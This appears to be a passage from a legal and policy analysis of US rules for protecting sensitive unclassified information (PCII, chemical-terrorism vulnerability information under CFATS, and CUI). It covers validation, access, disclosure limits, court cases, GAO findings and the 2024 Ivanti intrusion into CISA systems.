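A properly submitted document has full protection from the moment the programme office or a designated employee receives it. The office must acknowledge receipt within 30 calendar days and gives the submission a tracking number. If the paperwork is defective, the office must tell the company within the same 30 days, and the company then has another 30 days to correct it. If the company misses that deadline, the office can end the protection or supply a missing label itself.

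The programme manager then validates the submission by deciding whether the information meets the Act's requirements. The rule sets no deadline beyond "as soon as practicable", and the document stays protected in the meantime. If the manager initially decides that the information does not qualify, the company has 30 days to explain why it does, and it can withdraw the submission at any time before the final decision.

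The office also asks whether, if it still rejects the submission in its final decision, the company wants the document returned, destroyed, or kept by the government without the Act's protection. If the company does not reply, the office returns the document, or destroys it if returning it is impractical. This removes much of the risk of requesting protection, because a rejected submission need not stay in government files, where someone could obtain it through a FOIA request.

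The manager can approve a whole type of information in advance, known as a categorical inclusion, and skip individual review. A document of an approved type counts as validated on receipt if the company has attached the required statements. This is faster and gives the company more certainty, but nobody checks whether the particular document deserves protection.

### Marking, access and the end of protection

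After validation, the programme office marks the document as exempt from release under FOIA's Exemption 3 and adds a warning about penalties. CISA's *PCII Program Frequently Asked Questions* explains that only the programme manager or a designated employee can apply the marking, and that officials must also put it on anything they write using the document. Limiting who can apply the marking avoids the problem TSA had when almost any employee could designate a record as SSI. If a document qualifies as both SSI and PCII, only the PCII rules govern its disclosure.

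Only government employees and contractors with homeland-security duties can get access. They must complete training and have a need to know the specific information, and those outside the federal government must also sign a non-disclosure agreement. None of them needs a security clearance. CISA carries out background checks where practicable and can waive them in an emergency. According to CISA's *Fact Sheet PCIIMS* (2024), users find validated submissions by searching a digital library on the CISA Gateway system.

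The electricity company's competitors cannot join the system merely because they use the same vulnerable equipment. CISA can warn them or the public about a weakness, but it must protect the submitter's identity and leave out proprietary details. Without those details, another company's engineers may be unable to find the fault.

A state agency normally has to sign an agreement before it can receive PCII. It promises to use every available legal defence against requests under state disclosure laws, and to treat leaks by its staff as criminal or disciplinary matters. It may use the information only to protect infrastructure or to investigate or prosecute a crime. It needs CISA's permission and the submitter's written consent before sharing the information with anyone not already authorised, except its own certified contractors.

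Protection has no expiry date. Under the rule, CISA can lift protection from a validated document only if the submitter asks in writing or if the information turns out to have been customarily public when it was submitted. A description of a control system that the submitter scrapped ten years ago therefore stays protected, even if it has become harmless, unless one of those conditions applies.

### What the law prevents, and what it leaves open

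The main protections are in section 673 of title 6 of the U.S. Code (2024), which exempts the submission, including the submitter's identity, from disclosure under FOIA. If CISA shares the submission with a state or local government, that government's public-records law cannot force its release either. Submitting a document also does not forfeit any trade-secret protection or legal privilege the company already had.

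Neither the government nor a private party may use the submission directly in a civil lawsuit without the submitter's written consent. This protection applies only if the submission was made in good faith, but DHS's rule treats validation as conclusive proof of good faith. An opponent in court would therefore have difficulty arguing that a company submitted a damaging document just to keep it out of the case.

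Federal officials may not use the submission for purposes outside the Act without the same consent. DHS's rule bars regulators from using it for "collateral regulatory purposes" unless both the submitter and the programme manager agree in writing. An inspector who learns of a violation from a PCII document cannot base an enforcement action on that document. The Act also exempts PCII submissions from the usual restrictions on private contacts with officials who are deciding a case.

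The protection covers the submission, not the underlying facts. Under the Act, regulators and private parties may still obtain the same information by other lawful means and use it in any way the law permits. If a company's submission reveals a violation, an inspector can still find that violation during an ordinary inspection, and an agency with the power to demand the company's records can still do so.

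Federal officials may disclose PCII to Congress, to committees with jurisdiction over the subject, and to GAO. They may also disclose it to further a criminal investigation or prosecution. The Act does not list inspectors general, but DHS's rule allows disclosure to the department's own Inspector General without the submitter's consent. For AI developers, this would mean an embarrassing submission could still reach a congressional committee.

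A federal officer or employee who knowingly discloses PCII without authorisation faces a fine, up to one year in prison, or both, and must be removed from their job. This is harsher than the SSI regime, under which disclosure is not in itself a crime. The penalty would not apply to the outsiders who broke into CISA's systems in January 2024. It also does not apply to state officials or contractors, although other laws may, and CISA can bar anyone who misuses PCII from receiving more. If information leaks, CISA must normally tell the company that submitted it, but the company has no right under the Act to sue to enforce the Act's terms.

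The prohibition may also keep officials from reporting a danger. TSA lost the MacLean case because its ban on disclosing SSI came from a regulation, whereas the ban on disclosing PCII is in the Act itself. A federal employee who gave PCII to a reporter would therefore probably not have MacLean's defence. Congress amended the Act in 2012 to confirm that whistleblowers may disclose information obtained independently of a submission, but the amendment does not protect someone who knows about a danger only from the submission.

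### Few submissions in the early years

Legal protection did not bring in much information at first. According to GAO's *Information Sharing* (2006), the programme had received 289 submissions by January 2006, after almost two years. The programme office had validated 266 and rejected 14, eight were still under review, and one submitter had withdrawn. Many of the submissions were assessments of risks to individual sites in industries such as energy, food, banking and chemicals.

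The shortage occurred despite the office's efforts to publicise the programme. The office had prepared about 4,000 brochures and more than 2,300 fact sheets and had discussed the programme in over 30 trade articles. It had also trained about 750 potential users, roughly 650 of them within DHS. Outside DHS, only Maryland and a food-safety centre at the Food and Drug Administration had completed the accreditation needed to store PCII.

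Officials made little use of what they received. DHS had issued no advisories, alerts or warnings based on PCII. The National Security Agency used one submission while researching a cyber incident and found it valuable, but the submission did not change the agency's conclusions. DHS's intelligence analysts worked mainly on immediate threats and did not consider reports of long-term vulnerabilities essential.

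The PCII program had a few successes. DHS cybersecurity officials told GAO that owners had given them information important to an investigation and would not have done so without the Act. In another case, a state refused to give the Federal Emergency Management Agency information unless the agency could protect it. The agency asked the state to submit the information as PCII, then used it to develop general advice on dam security, which it presented at a workshop. Both examples rest on officials' own accounts, but they are evidence that the protections sometimes led people to share information they would otherwise have withheld.

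GAO found several reasons why companies were reluctant to submit information. DHS had not told them what information it needed or how it would use it. Companies feared leaks and future legal or regulatory action, and no court had yet upheld the Act's protections. DHS had also missed three of its own deadlines for the final rule, so companies did not know what terms would apply to their submissions.

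Companies also wanted more control over who received their information. Once a company had submitted a document, the programme manager decided which federal agencies could see it. Companies had to submit directly to DHS, even if they already trusted another agency, so a defence contractor could not give information to the Department of Defense and have it protected as PCII. The programme manager thought it was too risky at that stage to let other agencies accept submissions, because a mistake by one of them could destroy companies' trust in the whole programme.

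Even a company that trusted DHS might see little reason to take part, because the costs and risks of handing over a list of its weaknesses were clearer than the benefits. Companies expected better threat analysis in return, but GAO had earlier found that those who shared information with DHS did not consistently receive anything useful.

GAO recommended that DHS set a deadline for sending out the final rule for review, explain what information the government needed and how it would use that information, and attract more users, for instance by making it easier for states to share PCII. It also asked DHS to determine whether submissions would increase if companies could control who saw their information (GAO called this "originator control") or submit it directly to other agencies.

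GAO later closed all four recommendations as implemented. The 2006 rule let designated employees at other agencies receive submissions, introduced categorical inclusions and made sharing between authorised states easier. GAO did not list originator control among these changes, and under the current rule CISA still decides who in the federal government gets access. GAO cited answers on the programme's public website as evidence that DHS had explained its needs. The closures reflect DHS's actions and do not show that companies submitted more as a result.

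The submission and training figures date from the programme's first two years, so they are a poor guide to its present size. The programme was still running in July 2025, when CISA's *PCII Program Products Catalog* (2025) listed compulsory training for new users and programme officers, with an annual refresher for users. The catalogue gives little indication of how many companies were using the programme.

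### The copy that stays with the submitter

In June 2006, the California First Amendment Coalition asked Santa Clara County for its digital base map, which combined land parcels, streets, buildings, aerial photographs and property records. The county refused, although it was already selling the map to buyers who signed non-disclosure agreements. Eighteen organisations had signed, 15 of them government bodies. The coalition estimated that the parcel data alone would cost it about $250,000, and sued in October.

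The county argued, among other things, that federal law prohibited releasing the map because DHS had validated it as PCII. Pipelines of the Hetch Hetchy water system cross the area, and the county argued that someone could combine the map with public aerial photographs to find weak points and plan an attack.

The California Court of Appeal rejected the federal argument in *County of Santa Clara v. Superior Court of Santa Clara County* (2009). Justice McAdams, writing for the court, relied on the Act's provision on state disclosure laws, which applies to information only "if provided to a State or local government". Santa Clara had given the map to DHS, not received it from DHS. The court concluded that the Act protects information held by a government that receives it, but not the submitter's own copy.

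The county's reading would also have restricted the county's use of its own map. Federal law allows a state or local recipient to use PCII only to protect infrastructure or to investigate or prosecute a crime. If the map had become PCII, the county could hardly have gone on using it for ordinary business such as property taxes.

After the federal argument failed, the court weighed the public interest under California's records law. The map could help people check whether officials assessed property taxes, issued permits and distributed services fairly. An expert for the coalition testified that the map showed the strips of land reserved for the pipelines, not the exact location of the pipes, and that the county could remove those strips. The court ruled for disclosure and left only the fee for the trial court to settle. *Santa Clara County Releases Its Geodata* (Wisconsin State Cartographer's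 Office, 2009) reported the release, which ended a three-year dispute over public access to the data.

The decision does not bind courts outside California, but CISA takes the same position in its guidance. It tells submitters that the protections cover only the government's copy and that submitters may use their own copies as they see fit. It also warns state and local bodies that their originals may remain open to public requests and regulatory use.

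Private companies are not usually subject to public-records laws, so for them the more important question is whether an opponent in a lawsuit can obtain their copy, and the answer is less clear. The Department of Homeland Security's rule extends the ban on use in civil cases to drafts and copies that the submitter keeps, including their use in pretrial discovery, when each side can demand documents from the other. This conflicts with CISA's plain statement that the submitter's copy has no protection, and with the Act's provision that others may still obtain information independently. *Santa Clara* did not resolve the conflict, because it concerned a request for public records, not evidence in a civil suit.

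### Can a company use PCII to hide a safety problem?

Critics of this kind of secrecy worry that a company could submit an embarrassing report to keep it from regulators and the public. The risk is greatest where safety and security overlap. A weak valve in a chemical plant might be an easy target for an attacker, but it might also fail on its own. Information about the valve can qualify for protection because of the possible attack, even though the plant's neighbours have just as much reason to worry about an accident.

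Under the programme's guidance, a company cannot submit information to CISA in place of a report that the law requires, and the programme does not protect the company's own copy. McAdams quoted the legal scholar Bagley, who wrote in 2006 that companies "cannot use DHS as a 'black hole'" for information that would otherwise have come to light. If the plant must report the valve to a safety regulator, it must still do so after telling CISA, and the regulator can act on that report.

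This answers the objection well when the regulator has another way to learn about the problem. It is less convincing when no reporting rule covers the valve and inspectors do not know to look for it. Officials could then read about the danger in the company's submission but could not use the document to force a repair or to tell the neighbours which plant it concerns. They could issue a general warning or discuss the problem with the company, but nothing in part 29 requires the company to fix a weakness in return for protection.

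Defenders of the Act can respond that the company would otherwise have told nobody, so the submission leaves the public no worse off and gives the government a chance to help. The two cases that officials described to GAO support this. The argument fails for a company that would have told its regulator voluntarily, without the Act's restrictions, but chose PCII because it was available. GAO's count of submissions cannot show how often that happened.

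## Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information: mandatory chemical-site reports since 2006

From 2007 to 2023, operators of high-risk chemical sites in the United States had to tell the government in writing how someone might attack their sites and what they were doing to prevent it. Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI) is the protected information in those reports and in the government's responses to them. The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), a programme that CISA came to run, required the reports, whereas reporting under PCII is voluntary.

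### Why compulsory reports needed their own rule

A chemical plant may hold substances that an attacker could release, steal or contaminate. The Congressional Research Service (2006) considered the risk at any one plant very small but the possible consequences severe, and found evidence that many plants might lack adequate safeguards. Laws passed in 2002 required vulnerability assessments from only some chemical facilities.

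Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) wider authority in section 550 of its appropriations Act for 2007. DHS published draft rules for comment in December 2006, in *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* (2006), and issued an interim final rule in April 2007. In December 2014 Congress set out the programme in a fuller statute, which it later extended to July 2023.

None of the existing protections suited these reports. PCII covers only information that companies volunteer, and SSI covers transport. Exemption 4 was less useful in 2006 than it is now because the competitive-harm test still applied. An agency would have had to argue that revealing a security weakness, such as a gap in a fence, would help a rival chemical company, or that release would make such information harder to get in future, even though the agency could compel companies to provide it.

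The government also sent sensitive information back to private companies. In *ChemLock and Chemical-Terrorism Vulnerability Information*, a commentary on chemical-security regulation, Coyle gives this as the main reason the CVI rules bind the sites themselves. He contrasts CVI with other controlled categories that bind only agencies and their contractors, although SSI also binds private companies.

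### From a list of chemicals to a security plan

Under the eCFR's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards*, if a manufacturer acquired enough of a listed "chemical of interest" to reach the reporting threshold, it had 60 days to complete an initial survey called a Top-Screen. It completed the survey in the Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT), the programme's online reporting system. The survey covered the site's location, the chemicals it had, the amount of each, and how it stored them. A company officer, or someone the officer designated, had to attest that the answers were accurate.

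If a company ignored the survey, the department could presume that the site was high risk, inspect it, seek a civil penalty or, if appropriate, order it to stop operating. The rules exempted some places, including public water systems, defence and energy department sites, and facilities under separate port-security or nuclear rules.

If the department judged the site high risk, it placed the site in one of four tiers and required a security vulnerability assessment, normally within 90 days. The company had to identify its critical assets, the internal and external threats to them, the weaknesses in its defences, and the likelihood that an attack would succeed. It also had to say how well its existing defences worked. In a letter to companies, CISA (2024) said the assessments might mention incomplete documentation, untrained staff or a lack of resources.

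The company also had to submit a site security plan, normally within 120 days of being told to. The plan had to address every vulnerability in the assessment and meet performance standards on matters such as perimeter security, staff vetting, incident response and training. The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* puts the number at 18. The department could reject a plan for failing to meet a standard, but not for lacking a particular fence or alarm. Companies could therefore choose different defences, so a site's plan contained details that an attacker could not work out from the published rules.

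After the department gave a plan preliminary approval, inspectors visited the site before final approval. The company then had to audit its own compliance every year. Sites in the two highest tiers submitted a new Top-Screen about two years after approval, and those in the lower tiers after about three years. The department could then ask for a new assessment and plan.

Companies also used the online system to submit personal details of people seeking access to restricted areas, so that the government could check them against its terrorist-screening database. The system therefore held not only companies' sensitive information about weaknesses at their sites, but also the dates of birth and passport numbers of employees, contractors and visitors.

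The government could use these reports against the companies that wrote them. Under the U.S. Code (2023), if the department found that a site's assessment or plan was deficient, it had to notify the owner within 14 days and issue an order requiring compliance within 180 days. Continued non-compliance could lead to a civil penalty or a shutdown. Because a company had to fix each weakness it listed, it had a reason to understate its weaknesses. Inspections and penalties for knowingly false information counteracted this incentive. PCII addresses the same problem by restricting how regulators can use a company's submission.

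### What CVI covers and whom it binds

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Chemical-terrorism vulnerability information* (2024) protects information by type, as the SSI rule does. CVI includes vulnerability assessments, site security plans, information developed through the Top-Screen, inspection documents, required records, and the department's letters approving or rejecting a site's work. The department can add other similar chemical-security information. A company does not have to apply for protection, and no official has to validate the document first.

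Coyle notes that companies had to protect the reports they wrote for the programme but not the information they drew on to write them. An inventory that a plant keeps for ordinary business does not become CVI when someone copies its figures into a Top-Screen.

The CVI rule defines "covered person" more broadly than the SSI rule. It includes everyone with a need to know CVI, and anyone who gains access to information that they know, or should reasonably know, is CVI. The hacker who found the no-fly list on an airline's server was not a covered person under the SSI rule, but someone who found a chemical site's security plan the same way would have been one under the CVI rule, with a duty to protect the plan and report the exposure. The department would have had trouble enforcing that duty against a hacker abroad, and a journalist who received a leaked plan could have raised constitutional objections.

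Covered persons must mark CVI, keep unattended copies in a secure container such as a safe, and destroy the information when they no longer need it for security work. The rule sets no end date for protection. If a document is also PCII, covered persons must follow the PCII restrictions as well.

To get access, a person must have a need to know the particular information, for example to carry out, supervise or train for approved security work, or to give legal advice about it. According to CISA's *Disclosure of Chemical-Terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI)*, they must also be a CVI Authorized User, except in an emergency. The rule does not mention Authorized Users, but it lets the department attach conditions to access.

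To become an Authorized User, a person completes training and applies to CISA for an identification number. Anyone about to share a document is supposed to ask for that number and could check it with a help desk. Even with a valid number, a recipient can get a document only if the person sharing it judges, case by case, that the recipient has a need to know.

This system could admit many people quickly. CISA's *Revision of a Currently Approved Information Collection for Chemical-Terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI)* (2024) counts 11,444 applicants in 2020, 12,931 in 2021 and 14,252 in 2022, and estimates that an application takes half an hour. Applicants did not need a security clearance, but the department could require a background check and could require people outside the federal government to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

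The penalties for disclosure resemble those for SSI. The department can seek a civil penalty, order someone to retrieve the information or stop disclosing it, and discipline its own staff. CISA can also revoke a person's Authorized User status. The CVI rule does not make disclosure a crime, whereas a federal employee who knowingly leaks PCII can go to prison.

A federal whistleblower might be able to use Robert MacLean's defence, because the detailed ban on disclosure is in a regulation. The argument would be less certain than it was for SSI, because the CVI statute itself orders protection from public disclosure rather than just directing an agency to write rules.

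### Public requests and court cases

The statute gave the department a strong basis for refusing public requests. It stated that FOIA "shall not apply" to protected chemical-security information and cited Exemption 3, as a 2014 statute had to. State and local officials who received the information could not release it under their own disclosure laws. If only part of a document was CVI, the department could remove that part and release the rest. The secrecy provision did not prevent the department from giving the information to any member of Congress who asked.

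In enforcement cases, the law required courts and officials to treat CVI as if it were classified. It remained unclassified, and engineers could go on using it without clearances. The rule lets the government ask a judge privately for permission to remove CVI from evidence, replace it with a summary, or admit the facts it would tend to prove. The judge must look at the original and approve the substitute if it gives the defendant enough to prepare a defence. If the judge refuses, the government can appeal immediately.

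The rule makes CVI unavailable in civil or criminal cases unrelated to enforcing the programme, unless the Secretary of Homeland Security decides otherwise. A worker suing over an explosion could not rely on a judge to order disclosure of the plant's vulnerability assessment, even under a protective order. The 2006 law, by contrast, lets an injured airline passenger ask a federal judge for relevant SSI. The worker could still seek the plant's ordinary maintenance and inventory records, which are not CVI, but would have to know which records to request.

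### What firefighters and neighbours could learn

Secrecy about a chemical plant can also endanger the people it is meant to protect. Firefighters need to know what is stored at a site before they enter it, and nearby residents may want to know too. But an attacker could use some of the same information.

The 2014 Act allowed the department to share information with state and local officials who had a need to know and "the necessary security clearances". It also required the department to provide whatever information was necessary to prepare firefighters and other first responders for security incidents at these sites. The department had to send this information through a secure and fast system to suitable state and local officials and to fusion centres, which are state and regional offices where agencies share intelligence.

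This duty to share went further than the SSI and PCII rules. But the department still decided which officials should receive the information, and a local fire crew would benefit only if those officials passed it on before an emergency. CISA's guidance allows disclosure in an emergency to people without Authorized User status, but that helps only if the person holding the file is available when the crew arrives. Coyle proposes that any successor programme presume that local responders, police and congressional staff have a need to know, while still requiring them to keep the information from the public.

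Residents had no comparable right. The need-to-know rules contain no category for them, although the department can make individual exceptions. The regulation leaves other federal requirements in place, including those of the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Labor, so a report available under one of those agencies' laws does not become secret just because the same facts appear in a Top-Screen.

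Congress could monitor the programme's performance without seeing individual plans. Twice a year, the department had to report the number of covered sites and inspections and the average time it took to review a plan. It also had to explain in general terms why it had moved sites to lower tiers or removed them from the programme, without including details that readers could combine with other public information to identify a site. A resident could not use these reports to find out whether a particular plant was safe.

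### The programme ended but the files remained

Industrial Cyber's *CISA updates CFATS program landing page* (2023) reported that the programme's authority expired on 27 July 2023, after the Senate failed to pass a renewal. CISA could no longer require new reports, inspect sites or make companies follow the security plans it had approved. It encouraged companies to keep their defences in place and offered voluntary help through another programme, ChemLock.

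After the lapse, the online system still held material that companies had submitted since June 2007. The CVI rule requires the department to destroy information it no longer needs for its work, subject to federal record-keeping law, but sets no deadline for clearing the files if the programme ends. CISA also had a reason to keep them because it was preparing for a possible revival of the programme.

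The government had stopped using the reports to enforce better security, but the companies still faced the risk that someone could steal the reports and use them to plan an attack. Some of the older weaknesses had presumably been repaired, but others, such as a plant's layout, would have changed little.

### The intrusion of January 2024

On 19 January 2024, CISA ordered federal agencies to protect themselves against vulnerabilities in two products from the software company Ivanti. One was Ivanti Connect Secure, which CISA and other organisations used to give people remote access to internal networks. Four days later, an intrusion began through the Ivanti device attached to the chemical reporting system, according to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*.

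The intruder installed a webshell, a program for sending commands to a compromised machine, and used it several times over two days. On 25 and 26 January, a security researcher and one of CISA's vendors alerted the agency. CISA took the system offline and began an investigation. Its director, Jen Easterly, later told Congress that CISA had rapidly complied with its own emergency order, but did not say when.

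CISA said the intruder might have gained access to Top-Screen surveys, vulnerability assessments, site security plans, personal details submitted for vetting, and user accounts. Its investigation found no evidence that anyone had taken data or gone beyond the Ivanti device. CISA also told companies that all the information in the system was encrypted and that someone with the intruder's kind of access could not see the keys.

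DHS was more cautious in an April 2024 notice to Congress, which Senator Grassley (2025) published with a letter asking CISA for more information. The department called the chemical reporting system "antiquated" and said it could not rule out access or theft "with a high degree of confidence" because it had limited visibility into the system. It also disclosed that copies of the encryption keys were stored in the same system, although CISA believed the system's design would have hidden them from the intruder.

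The investigation was still under way in April, and CISA told companies in June that it had finished, so the later finding deserves somewhat more weight. But more analysis cannot recover activity that the system never recorded, and CISA's staff remained cautious. The Washington Times (2025) quotes Kelly Murray, who ran the chemical-security programme, telling those affected in July 2024, "We hope that our security measures worked." She added that CISA had no evidence that they had not. In March 2025 Grassley was still asking for the full forensic results. The public evidence neither shows nor rules out that someone stole the reports.

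### Five months to notify, and no addresses

On 25 March 2024, two months after the discovery, DHS decided that the intrusion was a "major incident" under federal information-security law. It notified Congress four days later. CyberScoop reported at the time that the breach might affect more than 100,000 people. The April notice gave a figure of 506,191 for the vetting records.

CISA's formal letters to companies are dated 20 June, almost five months after it took the system offline. The press had already identified the system in March. Easterly said CISA had also briefed organisations representing the affected companies, but did not say when. If a company first learned from the June letter that someone might have obtained its security plan, it had lost months in which it could have changed the plan.

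The people whose details companies had submitted were even harder to reach. CISA had no authority to collect their addresses or other contact details, so it asked companies to notify them or to send CISA the information it needed to do so. Companies did not have to do either, and CISA offered them no compensation. People vetted between December 2015 and July 2023 could enrol in 18 months of identity protection if they heard about the offer before the deadline of 2 February 2025.

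Collecting fewer personal details is normally good practice, and a list of home addresses would have made a theft more harmful. But without those addresses, CISA could not warn the people on its list. It could have reduced this problem by arranging in advance for companies to pass on a warning.

The official assessment of harm focused on these individuals, and a DHS privacy team rated the risk to them as moderate. That rating does not measure the chance that an attacker could use a stolen security plan. According to the notice, much of the information about chemical sites might be available from public sources. This is less reassuring for a vulnerability assessment, which combines scattered facts and adds the company's own judgement of its weaknesses.

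### The breach of the CISA Gateway

In March 2024, The Record's *CISA forced to take two systems offline last month after Ivanti compromise* cited an anonymous source in naming the Infrastructure Protection Gateway as a second compromised system. The gateway, which CISA had renamed the CISA Gateway in 2020, as SC Media reported, held information on how parts of the country's infrastructure depend on one another. CISA confirmed only that the breach affected two systems and declined to name them.

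Easterly confirmed in a letter to Grassley dated 1 August 2024 that Ivanti vulnerabilities had enabled compromises of both the CISA Gateway and the chemical reporting system. She added that CISA had seen no indication that anyone had improperly accessed or taken records from either.

Authorised users search the Gateway's digital library for companies' validated PCII submissions. The evidence shows at most that someone compromised the system through which officials reach PCII, and that CISA found no sign of stolen records. It does not prove that the intruder could open the library, and Easterly's letter did not mention PCII.

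The breaches show a weakness in protecting information mainly through rules for the people who handle it. CVI training, user numbers and need-to-know checks can stop an employee from sending a plan to the wrong person, but they do not stop an intruder who enters through a faulty network device. The CVI rule required "reasonable steps" to protect electronic data but set no technical standard for the system that held the data.

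Collecting the reports in one place made this weakness more serious. A single intrusion might now give an attacker the plans of a hundred chemical sites, which would otherwise have required breaking into many companies. The government needed to compare sites to rank their risks, but it did not necessarily need to keep every complete assessment online afterwards, and it had even less need to once the programme had ended. An agency that collected reports of several AI developers' unrepaired safeguard weaknesses would create a similar target.

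Coyle points out that this was the only known attack on the system in more than 15 years, and that nobody has identified any CVI that it exposed. That is a fair defence of the system's record, but weaker evidence about this breach, because CISA could see little of what happened inside the system.

### The legal status of CVI since the lapse

CISA still treats the old reports as CVI. In a November 2024 notice, CISA said that the chemical-security regulations, including those on information protection, were still published but "inactive". It continued to check that people seeking access were Authorized Users and to train those who were not. The online application was no longer available, so applicants filled in a form and emailed it back.

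CISA now cites a different law as its authority, part of section 652 of title 6 of the U.S. Code. That provision directs the agency to protect the material it receives from unauthorised disclosure and to ensure that officials use that material only for their duties. This is a reasonable basis for locking the files and controlling access to them, but the provision is much less specific than the lapsed CVI statute and differs from it in two ways that could matter.

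The lapse's effect on private companies is unclear. On its web page *Chemical-Terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI)*, updated after the lapse, CISA says it expects people holding CVI to protect it with the same care as before. But the law it now relies on applies to CISA, not to chemical companies or their contractors. If the CVI rule is inactive, it is hard to see how CISA could fine a company for breaking it, although contracts and non-disclosure agreements might still apply.

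The other is FOIA, which the passage CISA cites does not mention. Nor does the passage list particular types of record to withhold. A requester could argue that the passage does not qualify under Exemption 3, because a release that FOIA requires is not "unauthorised". CISA might answer that Congress had protected these reports when companies submitted them, and that the lapse ended the programme without removing the protection from old files. CISA did not address the point in its notice. Exemption 4 could still cover much of what companies wrote, but it would be a less certain basis for withholding the government's own inspection reports.

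According to Coyle, CISA never applied CVI protection to ChemLock, because it considered the voluntary programme separate and saw no legal authority for doing so. Companies that have sought CISA's help since the lapse might be able to submit their information as PCII instead, but they would have to follow the PCII programme's procedure.

In November 2024 the Biden administration wanted Congress to renew the chemical-security programme. Congress had apparently still not done so by August 2026, more than three years after the programme lapsed. The eCFR still carried the rules that month, but the legal authorities listed with them included no extension later than the one that expired in July 2023. The rules' presence in the eCFR does not show that they were in force, because CISA had called the same text inactive two years earlier.

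## Controlled Unclassified Information: one system for all agencies since 2010

SSI, PCII and CVI each protect information on one subject. Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) covers any subject on which a law, regulation or government-wide policy already requires or permits agencies to restrict unclassified information. These subjects include personal privacy, police investigations, business secrets and security. The system standardises how agencies mark, store and share this information, but gives them no power to restrict anything else.

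### More than a hundred labels

Before CUI, agencies made up their own labels for sensitive documents, such as "for official use only", and their own rules for handling them. GAO (2006) found 56 labels at the agencies it reviewed. A presidential memorandum printed in the Federal Register (2009) reported more than 107 labels across the government and over 130 procedures for labelling or handling the documents.

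An official who received a document from another agency might not know what its label meant or who else could see it. This mattered more after September 2001, when the government wanted its agencies to share information about terrorism. A 2004 law led to plans for an "Information Sharing Environment" for that purpose, which President Bush (2005) described in a memorandum of 16 December 2005. According to the Congressional Research Service's *"Sensitive But Unclassified" Information and Other Controls*, he also told agencies to standardise how they designated, marked and handled sensitive but unclassified information, and to send recommendations for government-wide standards to the Director of National Intelligence.

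Four days earlier, a senior official had told the newsletter *Secrecy News* that uniform procedures were "far too big a task to come to fruition". This was too pessimistic, but the work took more than a decade. In *Memorandum on Designation and Sharing of Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)*, Bush (2008) adopted CUI as the single designation for most of the sensitive information in the new sharing network. President Obama cancelled that memorandum in November 2010 and replaced it with Executive Order 13556, which applies to controlled information on every subject.

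The order, published in the Federal Register as *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2010), attributed inconsistent marking and needless limits on sharing to an "inefficient, confusing patchwork" of agency policies. Agencies had often kept these policies from the public, which made the problems worse. The order gave each agency 180 days to review every label it used and propose categories for the new system, each with a legal basis. Aftergood (2010), in *A New Policy on Controlled Unclassified Info*, pointed out that the order banned improvised markings and made the standard marking subject to outside approval and oversight. By contrast, TSA did not need outside approval for its SSI decisions.

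The National Coalition for History reported that a public registry of categories opened on the order's first anniversary. The National Archives did not issue the detailed rule, part 2002 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, until September 2016. The Archives has delegated oversight of the system to ISOO.

### What qualifies as CUI

Information qualifies as Controlled Unclassified Information only if the government, or someone acting on its behalf, created it or holds it. A law, regulation or government-wide policy must also require or permit agencies to control it.

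"Permit" is fairly broad under the rule. A law can permit control indirectly, for example by providing that an agency "may" release the information or "is responsible for protecting" it. An agency's general power to make decisions or assess risks is not enough. An official who finds a biological test report alarming therefore cannot make it CUI for that reason alone. The report must fit a category on the registry. If a suitable law exists but is not on the registry, the agency's senior official for CUI can submit it to ISOO.

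The registry lists each approved category with its legal basis, its marking and any special procedures for handling it or lifting control. Agencies may use only the categories in the registry. Under the order, the Archives cannot reject information that meets the legal test. It can settle conflicts between categories and choose the markings, but Congress and the agencies that write regulations largely determine what the registry contains. An agency with the power to regulate a subject could apparently supply the legal basis for a new category itself.

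The order also bars officials from designating information as CUI if there is significant doubt about whether they should. The SSI rule has no equivalent, and a TSA employee who was unsure had little reason not to mark a page as SSI.

### CUI Basic, CUI Specified and the three older regimes

Some laws require agencies to protect information without specifying how. This information is called CUI Basic, and the 2016 rule provides one standard set of controls for all of it. Information covered by laws or regulations with their own handling instructions is called CUI Specified, and those instructions take priority over the standard controls.

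SSI, PCII and CVI are all CUI Specified because each has a detailed rule on access, marking and disclosure. Those rules remain in force, and the CUI system adds a common page banner and a public place to look up which rules apply.

Where a Specified rule leaves some aspect of handling open, agencies normally apply the Basic controls. The SSI and CVI rules, for example, set no technical standard for computers, so a federal agency holding SSI or CVI must now meet the security level that the 2016 CUI rule sets for government systems holding CUI Basic. An airline with a copy of the no-fly list does not automatically have to meet any such standard, because the CUI rule binds organisations outside the executive branch only through agreements.

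The status of the old CVI files is less clear now that the chemical-security programme has lapsed. An agency may lift control once the law no longer requires it, but CISA relies on a surviving provision that directs it to protect the material from unauthorised disclosure. That wording is close to the "responsible for protecting" language that the CUI rule accepts, so the files would probably still qualify as CUI, at least as CUI Basic, even if the CVI rule no longer had any force.

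### Marking a document

Every document that contains CUI needs a banner with the word "CONTROLLED" or the letters "CUI". For CUI Specified, the banner must also name the category. The first page must show which agency designated the information, so readers know whom to ask about it. Where feasible, the agency must include a date or event after which control ends.

The rule encourages agencies to mark individual sections and paragraphs but does not require it. An agency that does so must mark the uncontrolled parts as well as the controlled ones. These marks are the most useful feature of the system for a document whose hazards are concentrated in a few pages, because staff can see at once what they may share. Without them, a report's harmless summary carries the same banner as its dangerous appendix if both contain some kind of CUI, and readers have to work out why.

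Information that qualifies as CUI needs protection even if nobody has marked it. Leftover labels such as "for official use only" are void under the rule, so staff have to check a document's contents to tell whether it is protected. Agencies are supposed to review documents from before November 2016 and re-mark those that qualify, but an agency's senior CUI official can waive this for stored files if the work would be excessively burdensome.

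The rule forbids marking information as CUI to conceal illegality, negligence, ineptitude or anything else embarrassing to a person or agency. The ban also covers embarrassment to the government's "partners", which seems to include a company that shares its findings. Wrongly marking information as CUI counts as misuse, as leaking it does, so an official can in principle get into trouble for withholding too much.

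### Who may see it

SSI, PCII and CVI limit access to people with a need to know, but the standard for CUI Basic is looser. Agencies should share it with anyone who has a "lawful Government purpose". This covers any activity that the government authorises or recognises as within its own legal powers or those of bodies such as state and local police. Recipients do not have to be federal employees or have security clearances. The sender must reasonably expect that the recipient is authorised to have the information and has a basic understanding of how to handle it.

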